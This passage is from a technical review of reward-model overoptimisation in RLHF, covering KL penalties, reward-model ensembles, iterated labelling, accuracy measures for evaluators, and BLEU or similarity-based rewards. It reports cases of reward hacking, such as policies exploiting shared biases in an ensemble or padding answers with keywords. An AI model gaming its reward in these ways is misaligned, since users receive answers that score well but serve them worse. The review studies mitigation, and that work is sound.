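The simplest remedy is to keep the policy near its starting point. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, they found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending training early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

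A strong enough penalty prevents over-optimisation, but in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* by Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), a single reward model required a penalty coefficient of 0.2, which reduced final performance considerably.

Early stopping is difficult because the proxy score keeps rising after quality peaks, so someone has to judge samples from the policy during training, or at least score them with an evaluator that the policy isn't optimising. Scialom's results suggest, however, that a second automatic metric can miss most of a collapse. A few hundred human judgements at each checkpoint would still cost far less than labelling enough pairs for a reward model.

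### Ensembles

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and tried three ways of combining their scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$. One takes the mean, one takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R_{\text{UWO}} = \bar{R} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i-\bar{R})^2.$$

Suppose the five models score one answer 3, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and all score another answer 1. The first answer has the higher mean, 1.2 to 1, because of one model's score of 3. The second ranks higher by lowest score, 1 to 0, and also under the disagreement penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$, 1 to 0.72.

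The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and the researchers deliberately made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation, while the mean did. With noisy labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 75% over the average single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but didn't end it. Combining them with a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, ended it with no notable loss of performance.

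Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models built from separately pretrained language models made better ensembles than models that differed only in their fine-tuning, but some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal reason for this. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel, and the policy converges on whatever the members' average score rewards, including any shared bias. Five copies of GAVA with different seeds would have been trained on the same labelled answers, so they would probably share its tendency to score plausible-looking answers highly.

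### Fresh labels

If the trouble comes from unfamiliar answers, one can label the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues did this with people, adding samples from successive policies to the training data. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. Suppose that a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and that $a$ and $b$ stay the same throughout. The final gold score then rises by

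$$b\,d\log k.$$

In the worked example, at $d = 4.5$, four stages would add $0.4 \times 4.5 \times \log 4 \approx 2.5$ to the gain, more than doubling it.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a gold model in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased with each round. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive. Most methods gained little after the third round, and no method they tested eliminated over-optimisation. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, ahead of using only the newest labels or averaging the successive reward models.

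The most reliable approach was to restart from the original model each round and train it on the improved reward model. When each round continued from the previous policy, training could not repair the damage from early over-optimisation, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Gao's estimate assumes that each stage continues from the last, which failed here, but it also assumes short stages, and Wolf's policies trained well past the peak in the first round. Continuing from the previous policy might work better if each round stopped early.

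Getting fresh labels for an automatic evaluator means asking people to mark the policy's latest answers, then retraining the evaluator on those marks. This brings back some of the human marking that the evaluator was meant to replace, though probably not most of it, since people would mark only a sample.

### How later work has revised the laws

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. A quadratic in $d$, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so the logarithm in Gao's formula may not be essential.

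Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

$M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, so they can't identify an answer better than the best of those. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $2M$ answers is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ better than a typical one. Separately, a policy limited to a KL divergence of $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The smaller limit applies, so the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would roughly double the useful KL budget and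 raise the achievable gain by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score for their smallest proxy, but plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the rule's exact form is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. They used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled answers rather than training a policy.

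If the rule holds, the low cost of automatic labels is a smaller advantage than it seems, because ten times as many comparisons produce only a small improvement. The theory also assumes that labels follow true quality, with some noise. Labels from a biased evaluator would lead the policy towards the answers that evaluator rates highest.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, examined LLM judges as the source of reward in creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on Reddit votes, trained smaller judges on its labels, and used each smaller judge to reward a policy by repeatedly ranking pairs of its new stories. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed test set than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only judges produced the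 policy with the higher peak gold rating. A reasoning judge saved partway through its training, at 79.2% accuracy, also produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge at 82.3%.

Some of their results seem at odds with Gao's. With reasoning judges, larger policies peaked much sooner, at around step 130 for 8 billion parameters and step 320 for 4 billion. Gao and colleagues measured the peak in KL divergence rather than steps, so this isn't a direct contradiction. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy also raised the peak gold rating, from 357 to 1,122 over the range tested. The KL divergence was still below 1 at that peak, so these policies had probably not moved far enough for a weak penalty to do harm.

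The gold ratings may be unreliable, because the gold judge was a verdict-only model from the same family as the small judges and may have shared their biases. In one setting, when the verdict-only judge's policy reached its highest gold rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. A different and much larger model compared stories from the two kinds of policy and chose the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

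## Which measure of agreement predicts the trained model's quality

Anyone choosing between evaluators would like a test that takes little compute and predicts, before any training, which one will produce the best model. The most direct way to find one is to train a model with each evaluator, ask people to compare the resulting models, and see which earlier measurement predicted their preferences. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with nine reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*.

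### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

The benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) tests whether reward models prefer the same answers as people, using 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena in which users chose between pairs of answers from 20 leading models of the time. It also tests whether reward models prefer right answers to wrong ones on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics and coding.

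For the training runs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored them all. Its top-scoring answer became the chosen one, and a lower-ranked answer, picked at random, became the rejected one. Frick and colleagues then trained a copy of Llama on each set of pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, without a reinforcement learning loop:

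$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the reward model's score. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained models over six days, without knowing which model was which.

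| Reward model | Accuracy on human pairs | Rank correlation over 20 models | Accuracy on right v. wrong answers | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 61% | 1189 |
| None (original Llama) | – | – | – | 1178 |
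| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 61% | 1172 |

Each Arena score is uncertain by about ten points. Four reward models clearly improved Llama, ArmoRM may have, and the other four made no detectable difference. Larger reward models weren't reliably better, since the largest finished last.

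### Verdicts on pairs predict better than rankings of models

Accuracy on human pairs best predicted the final scores, with a correlation of 0.71 in the table, compared with 0.60 for accuracy on right and wrong answers. The rank correlation over the 20 models, a system-level measure, had almost no predictive value (−0.05).

Skywork-Gemma ranked the 20 models almost exactly as users did, but it picked the answer that the user preferred only 56.6% of the time, less often than a rule that always picks the longer answer (59.8%). Its errors on single pairs evidently cancelled out over thousands of votes but not during training.

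RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time, was an even worse predictor. Among these nine models, higher RewardBench scores tended to go with lower Arena scores.

Frick and colleagues also rescaled reward models' scores in each category of prompt, such as coding, mathematics and easy questions, and found that scores near the bottom of a reward model's range predicted the trained model's quality better than the reward model's average did. For accuracy, the correlation peaked at 0.80. They infer that a reward model has to be reliable on every kind of prompt, because the policy can exploit a weakness in any one of them.

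That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only nine models. A correlation of 0.71 from nine points has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.08 to 0.93, and without the two Athene models, which some of the paper's authors built, the correlation falls to 0.28. The researchers also compared dozens of combinations of measure and category, so the highest correlation they found is probably higher than the same combination would produce on new reward models.

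The experiment also used a single base model and trained it with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers. Because the policy never writes new answers for the reward model to score, it has much less opportunity to exploit the reward model's flaws. Frick and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to PPO.

### Accuracy matters less once the policy writes its own answers

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested PPO directly in *RewardBench 2*. On most questions in their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. They also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers by Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, on tasks including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it chose was 0.87.

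They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. It scored 54.1 before training, on an average of nine tasks. (The best-of-16 column covers a different set of tasks, so the two columns are not comparable with each other.)

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, trained on similar prompts | 50–69 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
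| Three weak ones built on Tulu | 6–42 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 66–67 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 8B Instruct | 69–73 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

A very low benchmark score predicted a poor policy, but scores above about 50 all led to policies of much the same quality, as long as the reward model shared the policy's origin and had been trained on similar prompts. The two Tulu-based reward models trained on other prompts produced weaker policies despite their high scores. The three reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among finished answers, yet they barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own base model.

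They also scored the 17 reward models on PPE's human pairs. Without the three weak models, the correlation between that accuracy and the result of PPO is −0.29. So the measure that worked best for Frick and colleagues has no useful relation to the outcome here, though the outcome here is task scores rather than votes.

### Why an accurate reward can train slowly

Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure those gaps by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between two answers' scores:

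$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

Suppose a policy is equally likely to give three answers, whose true qualities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Evaluator A scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and so ranks every pair correctly. Evaluator B scores them 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, and so ranks one of the three pairs wrongly. B's reward variance is 0.06, about 900 times A's. If gradient ascent adjusts a separate logit for each answer, true quality initially rises 15 times as fast with B as with A. But with unlimited training, the policy would settle on the middle answer with B and on the best answer with A.

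Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $\mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, so a thousandfold drop in the reward's variance raises the minimum time tenfold, however accurate the reward model is.

In one experiment, Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, was trained with different reward models, and ArmoRM's scores stood in for true quality. Five ordinary reward models ranked 59% to 66% of the pairs of the model's answers correctly, and their scores had variances from 0.31 to 0.63. A sixth was ArmoRM with the differences between its scores compressed, so it ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. True quality rose much more slowly with this one than with less accurate reward models. Even uncompressed ArmoRM did worse than one of the ordinary reward models in the first couple of epochs, though the advantage of imperfect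 rewards faded with longer training.

After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in true quality was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. Averaging variance with accuracy, measured on both the policy's and other models' answers, gave a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial sixth model, and Razin and colleagues note that the relation can differ with other reward models. The "true" quality scores are also an imperfect measure, since they came from ArmoRM, which agreed with Chatbot Arena users on only 60.6% of pairs.

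Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may generally separate good answers from bad ones but give nearly equal scores to everything one policy writes. In another experiment with several policies and four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. Low variance might explain part of the trouble with Malik's Llama-based reward models, but nobody measured their variance. The effect of variance does explain why best-of-n sampling is more forgiving, since picking the top answer only requires ranking the answers correctly, however close their scores are.

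GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so compressing them evenly doesn't change the advantages. But the division also magnifies noise. Scores of 0.701, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.699 produce the same advantages as 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, so an evaluator whose scores bunch together, as GAVA's seem to, has to measure very small differences accurately.

### Harmless errors and wrong reasons

Two 2026 papers look for a better measure than plain accuracy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that some errors hardly affect training. If the policy's average score on a prompt is 0.5, and an evaluator gives a good answer 0.2 and a bad one 0.3, the order is wrong. But both scores are below average, so training is still unlikely to make the bad answer more probable.

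An error in the reward can even help training. Suppose the best answer deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the rest −1, and the policy seldom writes the best one. Training on these correct rewards first concentrates the policy on the mediocre answer, where progress can stall for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy learns the best answer without this delay. The same effect can make partial credit harmful. When one of two requirements was much easier than the other, a model rewarded for each separately sometimes learned only the easy one.

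Shang and colleagues therefore propose a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ordering if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, again treating ArmoRM's scores as the true quality. The new measure usually predicted the models' gains better than plain accuracy did, but no version reached a correlation of 0.4, and some correlations were negative.

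*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasons that LLM judges give for their verdicts. Two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on one of them). A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward rose. The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to compare the judges' explanations with reference explanations, and found that the judges often reached correct verdicts for the wrong reasons, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because of its bullet points. On the same benchmark, the reasons were wrong for 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59% of RRM-32B's.

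Across the judges tested, plain accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the policies' later benchmark results. Counting a verdict as correct only if its reasons were also sound raised this to between 0.92 and 0.96. The contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B, however, since the correlations for the other six judges work out at 0.65 to 0.81 for plain accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 with sound reasons. Plain accuracy was thus a fair guide for those six, but it did not identify the problem with RRM-32B, the one judge whose policy deteriorated, where a warning would have been most useful. The stricter measure can't be applied to an evaluator like GAVA, which outputs only a number and gives no reasons.

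*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that accuracy on its benchmark tracks results from best-of-n sampling and PPO much better than accuracy on other benchmarks does. It judges the trained policies by criteria tailored to the task. A test probably predicts best when it measures the same qualities as the final evaluation.

### How 65% accuracy can be enough

*LongReward* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) is more encouraging about modest accuracy. It evaluates answers to questions about long documents. A language model, GLM-4, scores each answer from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, logic, faithfulness to the document and completeness, and the reward is the average of the four scores. On 464 pairs labelled by hand, this reward agreed with people 66.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues note that this fits an earlier finding from the training of ChatGLM that about 65% agreement is enough to guide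 reinforcement learning.

Training with DPO on these scores raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on long-document tasks from 55.0 to 59.9, and GLM-4-9B's from 56.6 to 62.1, as graded by GPT-4o. Two of the paper's authors compared anonymised answers and preferred the trained Llama's 54% of the time and its starting version's 8% of the time.

The way the pairs were made helps explain this success. For each question, the policy generated ten answers, and only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones were used for training. Those two usually differ far more than a random pair. If quality and scores are jointly normal, an evaluator that ranks 66.2% of random pairs correctly will rank roughly 88% of these extreme pairs correctly. The remaining errors also tend to cancel out over thousands of questions, provided they are random.

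Training can improve a model even when the reward model agrees with people on less than 65% of pairs. A reward model that wasn't given the documents agreed with people on only 58.3% of the same pairs, but training on its scores raised the two averages to 56.2 and 59.9. In Frick's experiment, training with OffsetBias, which had an accuracy of 59.1%, improved Llama, while training with Skywork-Llama, which had an accuracy of 62.4%, did not.

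The LongReward result is consistent with the evidence against relying on accuracy. It shows that an evaluator with many errors can improve a policy when training uses clear contrasts from a fixed set of answers. Malik's and Lai's experiments show that one evaluator may improve a policy while another with similar accuracy may not, especially when the policy keeps writing new answers to score.

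## BLEU as a reward: the BLEUBERI experiment

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU as the reward in GRPO and got models nearly as good as those they trained with a modern reward model. BLEU, a metric designed in 2002 for machine translation, only counts words and phrases that a text shares with one or more references, so it seems an unlikely reward for a policy that keeps writing new answers.

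### How BLEU scores an answer

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the answer's n-grams that also appear in a reference. Each n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in any single reference, so repeating a word doesn't help. BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by a brevity penalty, BP:

$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\tfrac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big),\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

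Here $c$ is the length of the answer and $r$ the length of the reference closest to it in length.

Suppose the answer about Tesla's degree is "he never graduated from the university", and the references are "Tesla never graduated from the university in Graz" and "he left the university without a degree". Every word of the answer appears in a reference, so $p_1 = 6/6$. The phrase "he never" appears in neither, so $p_2 = 4/5$, $p_3 = 3/4$ and $p_4 = 2/3$. The geometric mean is 0.795. The answer has six words and the reference closer in length has seven, so the brevity penalty is $e^{-1/6} \approx 0.846$ and the BLEU score is 0.67. With only the first reference, the score would be 0.54.

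The wrong answer "Tesla graduated from the university in Graz" scores 0.84 against the same two references. Dropping "never" reverses the meaning but leaves only one phrase of each length without a match.

### Agreement with Chatbot Arena users

Chang and colleagues took 889 prompts from a 2023 Chatbot Arena dataset, each with two chatbots' answers and a user's choice between them. They left out ties. The dataset has no reference answers, so nine language models wrote them, from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet down to the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B.

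| Evaluator | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Prefer the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B reward model | 76.7% |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B reward model | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives the larger reward model's accuracy as 75.6%. BLEU's accuracy rose as Chang and colleagues added references, up to five, but the quality of the references also changed. Which model wrote them seems to matter more than how many there were. The set of two came from Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, and a Claude reference was included only from the set of four. One Claude reference alone gives over 72%, so the other four add at most about two points, and each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

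BLEU tended to be less accurate when the references were much longer than the chatbots' answers. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, and Claude's 1.6 times. Across the reference models, the correlation between this length gap and BLEU's accuracy was −0.78. Chang and colleagues suspect that unmatched phrases obscure the signal, but the brevity penalty may contribute as much. With very long references, it makes BLEU largely pick the longer answer. The penalty multiplies the score by a factor that is 50% higher for a 110-word answer than for a 100-word answer when the reference has 450 words, but only 16% higher when the reference has 160.

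### Why BLEU does better here than on long answers

In Xu and colleagues' study, ROUGE did worse than always picking the longer answer. BLEU beats that rule here by nine points.

Much of the difference is probably because the pairs here are easier. Skywork reward models of the same sizes score 14 and 21 points higher here than in Frick and colleagues' test, presumably because these older chatbots' answers differed more in quality.

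The prompts also suit BLEU because many specify a format. One asks for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The answer the user preferred has the same two language headings as the reference and the same figure, 6.1 billion, while the other answer gives a wrong figure. BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where correct answers can look very different from each other.

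Finally, people wrote Xu's references, while chatbots wrote BLEUBERI's, which resemble the answers in style. BLEU may therefore measure how closely an answer resembles the output of models that users already like. The low accuracy with Qwen2.5-0.5B's references fits that explanation, and the training runs test it further.

### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks, from the data used to train Tulu 3. Each prompt came with an answer, which served as the reference. People wrote 45% of these answers. The untrained model then answered every prompt, and the researchers kept the 5,000 prompts where its answers had the lowest BLEU scores.

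The researchers trained three base models, which had not yet been through a developer's chat training. Llama first needed ordinary training on the 50,000 answers before it could handle chat prompts. GRPO then ran for 1,250 steps, with eight answers per prompt, each up to 512 tokens long. For comparison, the researchers also trained models with Skywork-Llama-8B's scores as the reward, with random numbers as the reward, or to imitate the references (supervised fine-tuning). The table gives average scores on four benchmarks of chat instructions, judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

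| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitation, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward produced 89% of the improvement from training with the reward model on the larger Qwen model, 61% on the smaller one, and slightly over 100% on Llama. The runs with random rewards show that GRPO alone doesn't explain these improvements. But training the models to imitate the same references for the same number of steps worked better than BLEU on both Qwen models and about equally well on Llama. Anyone who has the references can therefore get similar benchmark scores without reinforcement learning.

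Training on harder prompts worked better. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 after training on the 1,000 hardest prompts, 40.7 after training on 1,000 random ones, and 33.4 after training on the 1,000 easiest, which was below the untrained model's score. On an easy prompt the answers already resemble the reference, so the remaining differences in BLEU may reflect wording more than quality.

The average of BLEU and the reward model's score matched people's pairwise preferences more often than either score alone, but training on it did not produce a better policy. With the same number of prompts, the policy trained on the average scored 43.9, compared with 45.3 for the one trained on BLEU and 44.1 for the one trained on the reward model.

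Two of the paper's co-authors, who had not seen any outputs before, compared answers to 120 prompts from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, without knowing which was which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the reward-model-trained version's answer in 47.5% of pairs, and may have preferred it more often than the BLEU-trained version's. Where both annotators expressed a preference, their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.34). The test makes a large difference in quality unlikely, but it is too small to show that the two models are equally good.

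Training on BLEU does not seem to have harmed accuracy. An automatic tool extracted claims from the models' answers and checked them by web search. On questions from AskHistorians, the BLEU-trained model scored 54.2, the model trained with a reward model scored 50.5, and the model trained for one pass to imitate the references scored 51.4. However, the tool only checks whether claims have support, so an answer can score well without addressing the question.

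### Closeness to a model that people like

Chang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 hard prompts with references from different sources.

| Source of references | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 data | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

BLEU does not seem to work by drawing the policy towards popular models. Gemini ranked first on Chatbot Arena at the time, DeepSeek fourth and Claude eleventh, but the policies trained on their references finished in the opposite order. Gemini's references left the policy almost exactly where it started, probably because they averaged 670 tokens and the policy could write only 512. References from the small Llama model worked nearly as well as Claude's.

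So the popularity of the reference's author explains little, at least among competent authors. The tests are consistent with a broader version of the idea, which is that BLEU may mainly teach a base model to reply as an assistant would. All the references are sensible replies to an instruction, which the untrained models often failed to write. For example, when asked for headlines about bio-energy, the untrained Qwen produced a data-processing exercise with some Korean in it.

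The experiment provides little evidence on whether a policy can surpass its references. An answer gets the maximum BLEU score by reproducing a reference, and a better answer in different words scores lower. The policy trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's references averaged 41.9, compared with 40.1 for Llama on the same benchmarks, which is a small sign that some improvement is possible. Nearly all of the advantage comes from one benchmark of difficult prompts, where Qwen's own knowledge may explain the gain. None of the BLEU-trained models in the main experiment matched the developer's chat version.

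Longer optimisation is also largely untested. Increasing the number of prompts from 1,000 to 5,000 raised the reward model's result from 44.1 to 45.9 but lowered BLEU's from 45.3 to 44.6. The difference is small, and the added prompts were easier, but it gives no reason to expect further gains from BLEU. Earlier training on word-overlap scores often produced poor text. Chang and colleagues credit stronger base models, better references and better algorithms for avoiding this, but they didn't track human judgements over a long run to see whether the problem returns.

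### Later tests of BLEU

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, using 10,000 randomly chosen prompts, a newer Skywork reward model and references written by GPT-4o-mini. Their scores are averages over five benchmarks, so they aren't comparable with those above.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
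| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Imitation | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| GRPO, reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| GRPO, their own reward | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

Training on BLEU produced worse results than both imitation and the reward model in every comparison. Jiang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their random prompts put BLEU at a disadvantage, judging by Chang's own results. The Llama results are harder to attribute to these factors. This model had already been trained to chat, and training on BLEU made it slightly worse. Imitating the same references improved it, so the references contained useful information that the model didn't learn through BLEU.

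*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compares the published BLEUBERI models with models trained from the same base models using a strong reward model. The BLEUBERI models averaged 11.6 for Llama and 19.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, while the other models averaged 24.0 and 30.2. The other models also learned to reason before answering, so the reward may account for only part of the gap.

BLEU is much faster than a reward model, but using it shortens training only slightly. Chang and colleagues found that a fast implementation scores an answer in 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 39 for the 8-billion-parameter reward model. In Jiang's runs, a training step took 122 seconds with BLEU and 132 with the reward model, because other work takes up most of each step. The larger saving is in data. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports a cost of about $40 for 60,000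 references from DeepSeek-V3, less than the price of a hundred human preference labels.

### Other rewards based on similarity

An embedding model can also be used to compare texts by meaning instead of by wording. It turns each text into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are. In *Reinforcement Learning with Supervised Alignment*, Lins and Xu (2025) had Llama 3 8B write three answers to each MS MARCO question and ranked them by similarity to the dataset's answer. They trained a reward model on the resulting pairs and used it in PPO. The policy did slightly worse than a supervised fine-tuned model on benchmarks similar to the training data, but better on other datasets and tasks.

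*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the similarity $s$ directly as the reward, but only above a threshold $\tau$:

$$R=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\Big).$$

With $\tau = 0.6$, a similarity of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.5, and anything up to 0.6 gets 0. The threshold avoids rewarding small differences between poor answers, but the policy learns nothing from a prompt if every answer falls below it. Embeddings probably share a weakness with BERTScore, which accepted "king" for "queen". *EAPO* (2026) reduces its reliance on any one measure by adding together a format check, ROUGE-L, a similarity score from a neural ranking model and an LLM judge's grade for the policy's reasoning.

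Jiang and colleagues' own reward compares only the most important words in the answer and the reference. A language model lists the key points an answer should cover and picks keywords for each from the reference, using about 15% of its text. For each point, the reward finds the longest series of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts, and divides its length by the number of keyword occurrences in whichever text has more. If the reference has "2003, Yangtze, extinct" and the answer has "2003, extinct", the score is 2/3. An answer that lists all three in order twice gets 3/6. Short programs also check whether the answer's length and formatting resemble the reference's.

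With Qwen2.5-3B, the style checks alone raised the average from 9.6 to 18.1, the keywords alone raised it to 28.3, and the two together raised it to 31.1. Some of the improvement comes from matching the length and layout of a good answer, but most of it depends on content. How the keywords were counted was also critical. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded the share of keywords present, regardless of order or repetition, the policy learned to write very long answers that included as many of them as possible, and the average fell to 17.8.

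## PrefBERT: a small evaluator trained on human ratings

BLEU and embedding similarity compare texts, but neither is trained on people's ratings of answers. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small evaluator, PrefBERT, on such ratings and used its scores directly as the reward in GRPO. Gabburo and colleagues had proposed something similar for GAVA, but PrefBERT rates the general quality of long answers, not just their correctness.

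### How PrefBERT scores an answer

PrefBERT is a version of ModernBERT, a language model with 150 million parameters. It reads a reference answer followed by a candidate answer and condenses the two into a vector $h$. It then outputs a score between 0 and 1:

$$\hat r=\sigma(w^\top h+b).$$

The training examples carry ratings $s$ from 1 to 5, which Li and colleagues rescale to the same range and fit by squared error:

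$$r=\frac{s-1}{4},\qquad \mathcal L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat r_i-r_i)^2.$$

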